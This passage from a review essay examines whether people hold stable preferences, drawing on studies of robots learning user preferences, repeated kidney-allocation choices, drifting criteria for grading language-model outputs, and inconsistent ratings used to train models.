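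The later work turns this browsing into features. It compares the behaviours that people played on the robot with those they passed over. A neural network gives each behaviour a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that behaviours from the same group end up close together. If A and P come from one group and N from the other, the network tries to minimise

max(d(A,P) − d(A,N) + α, 0)

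where d is the squared distance between two behaviours' features and α is a margin. If d(A,P) is 3, d(A,N) is 4 and α is 2, the penalty is 1, and it disappears once N is at least 2 further from A than P is. The system thus gets its features from what people found worth a closer look, and nobody has to name a criterion. But many of the behaviours people played had no obvious connection with the signal they were designing, because they were finding out what the robot could do. The features therefore reflect curiosity as well as preference.

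In a second study, 42 new people ranked behaviours, five at a time. The researchers measured how closely a weighted sum of the features matched each person's favourite. Features that used the browsing data did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. In 12 of those 13, the best features combined the browsing data with a standard technique, though no single combination did best throughout. The average match never rose above 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

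Each person's "true" preference in this test was the behaviour they ranked highest in that same session. They saw at most 50 behaviours, which the researchers picked for their similarity to signals designed by the first group. Their favourite might have changed if they had seen a different set.

The criteria people mention can also change as the robot gets better at its task. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people named their own criteria while comparing videos of a robot arm. For putting toast on a plate, they used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of videos, though some of these may have been synonyms. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, people at first compared whether it made each fold at all. Once it folded reliably, they compared wrinkles and alignment. They may have cared about wrinkles all along but had no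 reason to mention them until the robot could fold the shorts.

### Options that improve as people answer

People can find a good behaviour within minutes by browsing, but may never see one while answering a long series of information-gain questions. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving through Interaction* that the robot chooses behaviours its current weights score equally, because it cannot predict how the person will rank them. As the weights approach the person's own, the person also finds these behaviours about equally mediocre, and so sees no progress even though the robot's estimate is improving.

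Their algorithm, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES, a general search method that moves step by step towards options that people rank highly. It works as follows:

1. Describe a cloud of candidate behaviours by its centre and its spread in each direction.
2. Draw many samples from the cloud and sort them into as many clusters as there will be options.
3. Show the person the behaviour at the centre of each cluster.
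4. Ask the person to rank these behaviours from best to worst.
5. Update the probabilities of the weights by Bayes' rule, move the cloud towards the behaviours the person ranked highly, and stretch it in directions that seem promising.
6. Repeat until the person is satisfied.

For example, the only feature might be the height at which a robot arm hands over a cup. If the cloud is centred on 100 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the three cluster centres are at about 88, 100 and 112 cm. If the person ranks 112 first and the cloud's centre moves to 108 while its width stays the same, the next options are at about 96, 108 and 120 cm. Ordinary CMA-ES shows random samples, which might be 99, 101 and 104 cm, and most people would struggle to rank those. Clustering is also a faster substitute for calculating information gain. With 32 features, choosing a question took about 5 milliseconds,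 compared with more than 6 seconds for the full calculation.

One hundred simulated users each ranked four options 30 times. The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the true ones, averaged over the whole session. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
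| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Information gain found the users' weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when there were few features, but less accurately when there were many. CMA-ES-IG showed users better behaviours, judged by their true weights, regardless of the number of features. It also did so in four simulated robot tasks with four features each. Dennler and colleagues report that its accuracy in these tasks was never more than 0.03 worse than that of the other methods, but their averages for choosing a robot's voice contradict this, with CMA-ES-IG scoring 0.80 and information gain 0.85.

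Fourteen people then taught two real robots. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad or angry gestures. They ranked three behaviours at a time and could ask to see the behaviour the robot predicted they would like best. They could also save one as their favourite, because people in a pilot study had wanted to go back to behaviours they had seen earlier.

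| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Rank among the three (0 to 2, higher is better) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People thought CMA-ES-IG adapted to them significantly more than either alternative, and they preferred it overall. It was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. These results are good evidence that people like to see a robot respond to them, but much weaker evidence that the robot found what they wanted. If two people have no view about handover height, and one happens to rank 112 cm first while the other ranks 88 cm first, the first will see higher handovers next and the second will see lower ones. Both will see the robot adapt, and after a few rounds they may be choosing between entirely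 different sets of options.

### Telling people what a question is about

In another study by Bıyık and colleagues, a participant had trouble telling what the questions were meant to find out and wished the system would explain. Merker and colleagues add such an explanation to each query. Their system starts from demonstrations and sorts the features into those the demonstrations covered well, those they left unclear, and those a language model classifies as irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the unclear features, so choosing queries by information gain produces pairs that differ in those features.

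In simulations without explanations, robots using this starting point scored on average 13.0% better than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. An arm carrying a utensil near a stove scored 30.8% better after four questions. Its demonstrations had not made clear how far to stay from a person or whether the utensil could point at them. The 30.8% gain was the largest from 20 set-ups at any number of questions, so the averages are a better guide to what a user might gain.

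The explanations can keep the robot from learning about trade-offs. The simulation assumes that when the robot asks a person to focus on the distance to a laptop, they ignore everything else. Their answer then shows that they prefer a greater distance, but not how much cup tilt they would accept for an extra centimetre. When only one feature was unclear, explanations helped at first, but performance fell as the questions continued because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others.

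Twelve people tested the method by choosing between ways for a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. Explanations and better-targeted questions each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but people did not significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. Both wanted to decide how much of one feature to trade for another, which the request to focus on one feature discourages.

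As in Tung and colleagues' study, participants were told what to prefer. The researchers gave everyone four objectives, such as staying away from the laptop, and showed them three examples of the behaviour they were supposed to want. A simulated teacher had provided the unclear demonstrations. When the robot asked people to focus on the laptop, it directed them to one of the objectives they had been given. The explanation would have improved the score whether it helped people express a view or gave them one.

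### Finding a preference or steering it

| Study | Whose preference | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, easy questions | Participants' own, after ranking the features | Ease of answering, choice between two final behaviours |
| Tung and colleagues | Assigned | Match with the assigned weights, ease, workload |
| *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* | Participants' own | Fit to rankings from the same session |
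| Dennler and colleagues, CMA-ES-IG | Participants' own | Ratings of adaptation and ease, preferred algorithm |
| Merker and colleagues | Assigned | Match with the assigned weights, ease, understanding, workload |

None of these studies tested whether people kept the same preference on a later day, or whether they would have reached it from a different set of behaviours. Part of the reason is that researchers cannot observe a preference directly. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) make this point in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, about 876 corrections that 120 people gave a robot. They judge the learned values by how well they predict people's goals and when people will step in. Assigning people a preference gives researchers a right answer to compare with, but it prevents them from seeing whether people had a preference of their own.

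A robot's confident estimate also doesn't show that the user has an exchange rate. Suppose the office owner has none and tosses a coin whenever the robot offers a detour of one metre and 8 seconds. If the robot asks four times and the owner accepts twice and refuses twice, the probability it assigns to a rate of 8 seconds per metre rises from 33% to 74%.

Browsing probably helps people give better answers by showing them what the robot can do, much as students were better at judging a CD player's sound quality once they knew the normal range. It is less clear that browsing reveals how much of one quality people would trade for another, because what they find depends on which behaviours the engineer put in the database and which appear first.

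An engineer could test whether people have settled preferences by starting CMA-ES-IG's search at a handover height of 80 cm for half the users and 120 cm for the rest. If they do, the two groups should finish at about the same average height. If the group that started higher also finishes higher, either the starting point influenced their choices or people stopped searching too soon. Repeating the search a week later with the starting points swapped would show whether each person returns to their earlier choice or follows the new starting point.

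## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

The robot studies rarely asked anyone the same question on another day. Researchers at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University did this with choices about who should receive a kidney. There are fewer donated kidneys than patients who need them, and in the United States computer systems already help to match the two. Some researchers want such systems to reflect the public's moral views. They show people pairs of imaginary patients, ask who should get the only available kidney, and fit weights to the answers, much as an engineer would with pairs of robot routes. This works only if someone who chooses a parent of three over a patient who would live ten years longer would make the same choice next week.

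### Ten sessions with the same six pairs

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) made the first measurement of how consistently people repeat their kidney allocation choices. They invited people to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session asked them to choose between the patients in 60 pairs, including six pairs that appeared every time. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that almost everyone decided the same way, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided the group. Only five of the 52 answered all six pairs the same way every time.

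Few of these changes can have been misclicks. After each choice, a window named the patient about to get the kidney and let people go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, and they changed their answers most often when the weights fitted to their choices scored the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some people may have been indifferent between such patients. An indifferent person's answers can change from day to day without any change in their preferences.

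### Three to five sessions with 404 people

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with far more people. It analyses the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. These people were probably more careful than the rest, so the results may overstate how consistent the public would be.

Sessions were about two days apart, and each again had 60 pairs. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the feature order shuffled.

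In the two easiest pairs, nearly every feature favoured the same patient. In the next two pairs, each patient was favoured by two features and the other four were equal. In one of these, patient A was obese and had no children, but didn't drink and had no convictions. Patient B was of normal weight and had three children, but had one drink a day and two convictions for violent crime. In the two hardest pairs, the patients differed on all eight features, with roughly half favouring each.

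The researchers define response stability for a pair of patients as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were most stable on the two easy pairs.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they were. Someone who picks patient A five times out of six has a stability of 83%, but two of their answers drawn at random will disagree a third of the time. Someone who chose by tossing a coin six times would have a stability of 66% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. On a scale from guessing to perfect consistency, a stability of 80% is therefore less than halfway, while 94% is more than four fifths of the way.

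People change their answers about as often on other close questions. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, people who repeated a choice between gambles they valued almost equally gave the same answer 71% of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone in each of six stories should sacrifice one life to save five, then asked them again about a week later. On average, people reversed 14% of their judgements.

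Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, when they used more features, and when they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with similar scores cannot show this, because noise would produce it too. Under the noisy-choice model from the opening section, a person with fixed weights departs from their usual answer 6% of the time when the two patients' scores differ by 2.8, and 20% of the time when they differ by 1.4.

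### Whether the weights change as well

Six repeated pairs say little about how a person decides in general, so the researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers. They had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs and counted how often the predictions matched. Model stability corrects this count for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

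If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

However, a model fitted to 60 answers is rough, and two rough models will disagree even if the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by generating answers from a fixed rule, which favoured the patient who had waited longer, then the one with more dependants, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed on only 89% of pairs of patients. For real participants the figure was 80%, so more than half of the disagreement would have appeared even in someone who followed a fixed rule. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, not much less than the 80% for two sessions of the same person.

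A better test uses the time between sessions. If people's weights change gradually, distant sessions should agree less than neighbouring ones, whereas noise should affect both equally. In the 2025 study, agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on both measures. They counted 147 people as stable on both and 153 as unstable on both. Another 49 had stable responses but unstable models, and 55 had the reverse. A median split labels half of any group unstable, however consistent its members are. The model measure adds up agreement over successive sessions, so as defined, someone who completed three sessions scores lower than an equally consistent person who completed five.

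People with stable responses tended to give more weight to their most important feature and less to the others as the sessions went on. People with unstable responses but stable models used many features throughout. People with unstable responses and unstable models used the most features, and their weights changed the most. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the size of these changes, but their measure is a running total, so it can only go up. People who were unstable on both also answered faster than those with only unstable responses, so some of them may have been paying less attention.

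Unstable people were harder to predict. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points with GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group less accurately. The definition of instability partly explains the gap, because a person counts as unstable when a model of one session doesn't match a model of the next.

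According to the researchers' regression, a model trained on an unstable person's first session gets about 27% of comparisons wrong ten answers later and 31% wrong two hundred answers later. For stable people the figures are 15% and 17%. The gap between the two groups is therefore about 12 points early on and grows only to about 14. Noise or a badly fitting model would produce a gap that is there from the start, while changes in people's weights would make it grow over time.

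### What people thought they were weighing

The 132 people who finished all five sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them, ranked the eight features, and could describe their strategy in words. An appendix to *Moral Change or Noise?* compares these reports with the weights of the features in the fitted models. People with stable responses gave the scores that were furthest from those weights. They decided mostly by a few features but reported that several more had mattered. The differences between groups were only just significant for the scores, and were not significant for the rankings or written descriptions.

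These people had made about 300 choices by then, so lack of practice is a poor explanation. The scoring scale, which ran from −3 to 3, may be a better one. Among features with nonzero scores, a person could make one count at most three times as much as another. Someone who decides by years of life and uses drinking only to break ties could also truthfully call both relevant, even though a model would give drinking almost no weight.

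### Rules that people revise as they talk

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, came closer to asking for a specification in advance. They interviewed 20 members of the public, who imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules. Participants first said which facts about a patient should and should not count, then chose between patients in three pairs. The first pair required a trade-off between two features the participant had called relevant. People in the 2024 study had wavered on the other two pairs.

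Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature should count. One had ruled out the hours a patient could work after the transplant, but found themselves using those hours as a sign of quality of life when comparing the second pair of patients. Two others revised their view of dependants when they had to give reasons for it, which someone writing a specification could also do without seeing any options. The other 16 kept to their lists of relevant features, though three pairs are a weak test.

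Many participants chose a weighted sum as the best description of how they decided, but hardly anyone could give exact weights. When the interviewer asked, they could say only that one feature counted for more than another. Half the participants also used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. One treated dependants as a yes-or-no matter, because losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Another went by years of life and looked at dependants only if the years were close. Some ignored small differences until one feature was left, and some gave each patient points. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" after picking the patient with a dependant in the third pair.

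Such shortcuts could explain some of the wavering on close pairs. In the second pair, one patient stood to gain 25 years and the other 20. Someone who chooses by years of life gained unless the numbers are close has to judge whether a five-year difference is close. They may judge this differently on Tuesday and Friday, even if they care just as much about years of life on both days. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tries to model rules of this kind. One of its simulated decision-makers takes the logarithm of the life gained, so going from one extra decade to two counts for more than going from two to three.

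### Choosing questions from unreliable answers

A system that picks its own questions uses earlier answers both to estimate the weights and to decide what to ask next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated what happens when those answers are misleading. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons. One active method asked about the pair whose options scored most nearly equal under its current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, chose pairs by information gain, as some of the assistive robots did. The researchers compared both methods with choosing pairs at random by testing how well the learned weights predicted 1,000 new choices.

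Both active methods beat random questions every time when preferences were stable, there was no noise and the formula was right. The table shows what happened when one of these assumptions failed.

| What went wrong | Active questions did better | Active questions did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed partway | Five features, especially after an early change (Bayesian method) | Ten features, with a change after 20 or 30 answers |
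| The person used if-then rules | Many features, and then only slightly (Bayesian method) | Few features |
| Features interacted | Few interactions | Many interactions |
| The system lacked some features | Few missing | Many missing |
| Noise in comparing the two scores | Even with a lot of noise (Bayesian method) | A lot of noise (nearest-to-equal method) |
| Noise in the weights themselves | Very little noise | Almost any other amount |

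A change of preference does the most harm because the system uses old answers to choose new questions. Suppose a person at first treats one child as worth nine extra years of life. After 20 answers the system has narrowed the figure to between eight and ten, so it asks about one child against nine years. The person then decides that children shouldn't count and picks whoever would live longer. From the next answer the system can infer only that a child is worth less than nine years, and it still has 20 answers that point to about nine. A system that asks at random also keeps its old answers, but it may soon offer one child against a single extra year, and the same choice would then show that a child is worth less than one year. With more features, the active system has more weights to relearn in this way.

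If the formula is wrong, the system picks questions that would be informative about someone who followed it. If the weights vary from one question to the next, there is no fixed boundary to locate, however carefully the questions are chosen. Noise in comparing the scores does less damage because the boundary stays fixed, and a Bayesian system can allow for mistakes near it.

These results come from simulated people, some of whom changed their preferences abruptly and completely. When simulated people instead went from using all the features to using only their top four, the active methods recovered well and beat random questions. The kidney participants who simplified did so gradually, so they are probably closer to these milder cases. A system could also ignore the first answers or give recent ones more weight, but its designer would have to know that early answers are unreliable. *Provably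 Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) makes no such adjustment and leaves changing preferences to future work.

### The earlier answer or the later one

Suppose a woman gives the kidney to the parent of three in her first session and to the patient with no convictions in her fifth. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow her earlier answer, her later one, an average of the two, or neither. They argue that it depends on why she changed her answer.

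She may have thought about whether a criminal record should affect medical care and decided that it should. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that changing a moral judgement for a reason is no cause for concern, and the system should then follow her later answer. If she has no reason for the change, they see no basis for trusting one answer over the other.

Or she may have stopped reading all eight features and now look only at convictions. The earlier answer is the better guide if she did this because she was tired, and the later one is better if she learned from comparing dozens of patients that convictions mattered most to her. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices cannot distinguish these cases, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The timing of the choices could also help distinguish them, because tiredness builds up during a 22-minute session and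 should have worn off two days later. Someone who had dropped features out of fatigue should therefore use them again at the start of the next session, whereas someone who had settled on a simpler rule or was bored with the whole study would not.

She may also find the two patients about equally deserving and choose one more or less at random. In that case, the system should give neither answer much weight and record a near tie. A hospital could settle such ties by lottery, which would be fairer to the patients than relying on whichever answer she gave that day.

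There is no general reason to prefer later answers in these studies. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting people's judgements of a chatbot's advice again after they have acted on it, because by then they know how it turned out. The kidney participants chose between imaginary patients, so they had no outcomes to learn from. Answering the questions may also have changed their preferences. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice alters preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with, as they probably were for close pairs.

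Still, most repeated answers did not change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the easy kidney pairs, on which people gave their usual answer about 94% of the time or more, even though the repeats were days apart and listed the features in a new order each time. If people had based their answers on whichever feature they read first, the shuffling would have changed far more answers. But repeating a question is a weak test of whether people form their preferences only when asked, and it remains quite plausible that they do so on the hardest pairs.

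People can also repeat a choice without giving the options the same relative values. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions*, people said whether they would rather be dead or in the worst health state that a questionnaire could describe. When they answered again later, 83% made the same choice. But agreement between the numbers they gave each time for how the two compared was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was no higher among people whose choice had stayed the same.

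## Criteria for judging language-model outputs

The kidney participants compared patients on the same eight features in every session. People who grade a language model's answers have no such list, so they must decide what to look for as well as how much it matters. Developers usually try to do this in advance by writing down what a good answer must do. They then turn each requirement into an automatic test and run the tests on thousands of answers that nobody will read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool to help with this and watched people change their requirements while using it, a change they named criteria drift.

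### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria based on the instructions a developer has written for a language model. The developer can edit or delete these and add others. A model then writes several candidate tests for each criterion, either as short programs or as questions for another model to answer. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the test for each criterion that best fits those marks. A test fits well if it fails many of the bad outputs and few of the good ones.

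Nine people who built language-model products for a living could each use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. They checked answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. It was instructed not to extract hashtags.

Eight of the nine people were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Even so, five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer. One of the five, who had graded some answers before choosing any criteria, said they had found rules while grading that were not in the instructions. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had marked an answer as bad if any extracted item was not a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

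Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people needed criteria to grade the model's answers but had to grade answers to find their criteria. They conclude that nobody can settle all their criteria before grading. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because people were adapting their criteria to the model's answers, much as teachers revise a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes.

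The participants' criteria clearly drifted, but nine people and one task can't support so strong a conclusion. Most participants began with the tool's suggestions, so the study doesn't show how much they could have written down with effort. People who list their objectives for a decision also leave out about half at first, but a simple warning helps them find more.

The changes also had different causes. The two people who relaxed "every item" to "most items" may never have meant the rule strictly, like the warehouse participants who let the robot break their own rules. Or they may have lowered their standards to what GPT-3.5 could do, in which case they would have kept "every item" with a better model.

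The problem with the hashtag rule was partly its wording. One participant did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same test, which checked for the hashtag character and suited only the second participant. A third was unsure whether the name alone was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." This is the best evidence in the study that someone had no preference before seeing an example.

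Shankar and colleagues also compared criteria they had chosen themselves with criteria from a fully automatic system. For product descriptions, their four tests caught 73% of the bad answers and the system's nine tests caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical calls, both sets caught 33%. But the researchers chose their criteria after grading every answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well criteria written beforehand would have done.

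### Before and after reading three answers

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the criteria people set before and after reading language models' answers. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's help. Each participant read a request to a language model, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease or a hint for a half-solved equation, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. Everyone did this for three requests, and five language models did the same task.

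Szymanski and colleagues report averages for each theme, such as diet safety or formatting. Adding these up gives the following totals:

| Average number of criteria | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| Lay people, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Language models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 |
| Maths teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay people, maths | 13.4 | 14.4 |
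| Language models, maths | 25.8 | 17.6 |

The experts could state many criteria in advance. Before reading any answers, dietitians specified minimum amounts of protein, limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits. But they wrote nothing about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read some, when they wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about it. Neither group of experts mentioned formatting before seeing answers, whereas lay people did so from the start.

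These counts are a poor measure of how many criteria people changed their minds about, because the second column combines new criteria with reworded old ones. A drop also doesn't mean that people lost interest in a theme. Beforehand, dietitians wrote 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, compared with 0.6 afterwards, but someone who had already written such a criterion had no reason to write it again.

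### Insight or a reaction to the examples

Szymanski and colleagues wonder how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers people saw. They compare such a reaction to overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. After reading the answers, experts, lay people and models all tended to write criteria about features of those answers. When one answer began by saying that a product was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say this "right away". However, all three groups had read the same three answers, so their criteria would have converged whether the answers reminded them of standards they shared or gave them new ones.

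Some of the later criteria contradict the answers, so they cannot have been copied from them. One answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and a dietitian added that answers should include neither. Dietitians had ruled out other diets before seeing the answers, so she probably already held this view and had not thought to mention it. Criteria in favour of something in an answer are harder to interpret. A dietitian who asks for bulleted lists after reading a bulleted answer may have always liked them or may have started to like them only after reading it.

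An experimenter could test whether examples shape the dietitians' criteria by giving half of them answers with bulleted lists and the other half the same content in paragraphs. If both groups then asked for lists, they probably already preferred them, but if each group approved of the format it had seen, the examples had shaped their criteria.

Shankar and colleagues recommend refining criteria and grading answers together, and one of their participants thought everyone should look at 20 examples first. Szymanski and colleagues instead want experts to write their criteria before they see any answers, so that a flawed answer cannot lower their standards, and to review answers afterwards if there is money for it. This second approach seems better for experts, since they can still learn from the examples and there is a record of what each person thought beforehand. But Szymanski and colleagues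 did not test whether criteria written before or after seeing answers produce more reliable scores.

### Do revised criteria work on new material?

If criteria drift reflects insight, people should judge new answers better with their revised criteria than with their original ones. Several tools from 2026 make it easier to revise criteria, but most of the evidence for them does not test this.

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, let people write a rubric, which is a table of criteria with a description of each level of quality. The user also gives each criterion a percentage weight. A language model then picks a level for each criterion in a piece of writing, and the overall score out of 100 is

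score = (w1·s1 + w2·s2 + …)/L

where w is a criterion's weight, s is the level the text reached and L is the number of levels. With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, a text that reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 scores 56. One more level on the third criterion adds 6 points and one more on the second adds 4, so the user has stated an exchange rate, perhaps without noticing. Users can ask why a text got a certain level and what would raise it. They can get the same feedback on the rubric itself, which the model judges against a "rubric of rubrics".

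In one experiment, 48 people revised essays. Those who used iRULER improved their essays more than those who got only general comments, and they also improved more on a later essay without help. But all the essays were judged by a standard rubric that no participant had revised. In another experiment, 36 people wrote their own rubrics. Rubrics written with iRULER scored 86 on average, compared with 80 and 78 in the two other groups, but a model assigned these scores using the rubric of rubrics. That rubric gives higher scores for clear wording and distinct levels, which a rubric can have without capturing what its author cares about.

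Only six people alternated between writing a rubric and using it. One narrowed the criterion for organisation after noticing that it also covered grammar. This corrected the wording, not the preference. Another said that applying the rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but that judging the rubric and the essay at once was overwhelming. Scores for both rubrics and texts rose, but there was no comparison group and nobody tried the revised rubrics on new texts. These results are evidence that people find revision useful, but they don't show that the later criteria are better.

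*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system that starts from the material to be scored instead of a list of criteria. Attune has a language model compare pairs of records, such as descriptions of injured patients, and turns the model's reasons into criteria. It then chooses scores that contradict as few of these comparisons as possible. If the user moves a patient to a different score or edits a rule, Attune rescores the others.

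Corrections can carry over to records that nobody has corrected. When Attune scored 500 school essays from 1 to 6, it matched the experts' scores 18% of the time. One correctly scored example for each level raised this to 43%. On 86 simulated patients, adding official triage rules raised the match rate from 60% to 86%. However, Chopra and colleagues took the examples and rules from the datasets, so they tested the effect of correct feedback, not whether a person's second thoughts are right.

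Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law also used Attune, and rated both the quality of its scores and their control over them at 4 out of 5 on average. Some added one or two criteria to the list and some deleted up to three, but they rarely returned to it after checking it once. Their criteria seem to have drifted less than those of Shankar and colleagues' participants, although people may simply accept a list that looks plausible.

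The experts spent most of their remaining time changing how the criteria combined. An emergency surgeon wanted altered consciousness to count for more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury, which a single fixed weight cannot express. A teaching assistant preferred to add and subtract points for separate features of an essay. Even people who agree on the criteria may therefore need different formulas for combining them.

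*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tested revised rubrics on new documents, but the reviewers whose criteria the rubrics were meant to capture never wrote or revised one themselves. Instead, a language model inferred a rubric from the comments reviewers had left on particular passages. Over ten rounds, it used the rubric to predict comments, compared its predictions with the real ones, and revised the rubric. It then predicted comments on documents it had not seen, and a model scored from 0 to 10 how well these matched the reviewers' comments.

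| | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Revision helped a little, but most of the average gain came from having a rubric at all. For research proposals, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the seven tasks not listed separately, a language model had written the comments from a known rubric, which is probably easier to recover than a real reviewer's standards. The revised rubric for proposals does look more complete. It grew from five items to nine, and one of the new items is against literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

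These revisions improved the model's description of the reviewer's criteria, but the comments it learned from stayed the same. The method therefore assumes that a reviewer has one set of standards. If a reviewer became stricter halfway through, the model would search for one rubric that fits both halves.

None of these studies compares how a person's original and revised criteria perform on new answers. A researcher could score a fresh batch of answers with each version and see which scores better match the person's own judgement of those answers. Ideally, the researcher would collect that judgement a week later, because the shifts in how people weigh criteria when making a choice often fade by then.

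### Ratings that may not be preferences

Companies also use people's judgements of answers to train language models. The raters often score or compare answers without writing any criteria, which avoids asking them for a specification but assumes that each rating reflects a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not, and divide them into four types:

| Type of response | Where it comes from | What to do with it |
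|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may not be firm yet | Train the model on it |

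To tell them apart, they propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat the same item later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask about different items that involve the same value. Consistency is an imperfect sign of a preference, though. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice marked an answer as bad only to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. In a consistency test, those grades would have counted as evidence of a preference.

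Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of model replies. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs (20%). They also report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if people with many pairs were much more consistent than people with few, or if the second figure leaves out some of the consistent raters.

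In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings mentioned in the opening section, 36% of the 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. But in 392 of the 673 pairs, one request really was worse than the other, so a careful rater should score them differently. Among the pairs with reworded requests, 29% were inconsistent.

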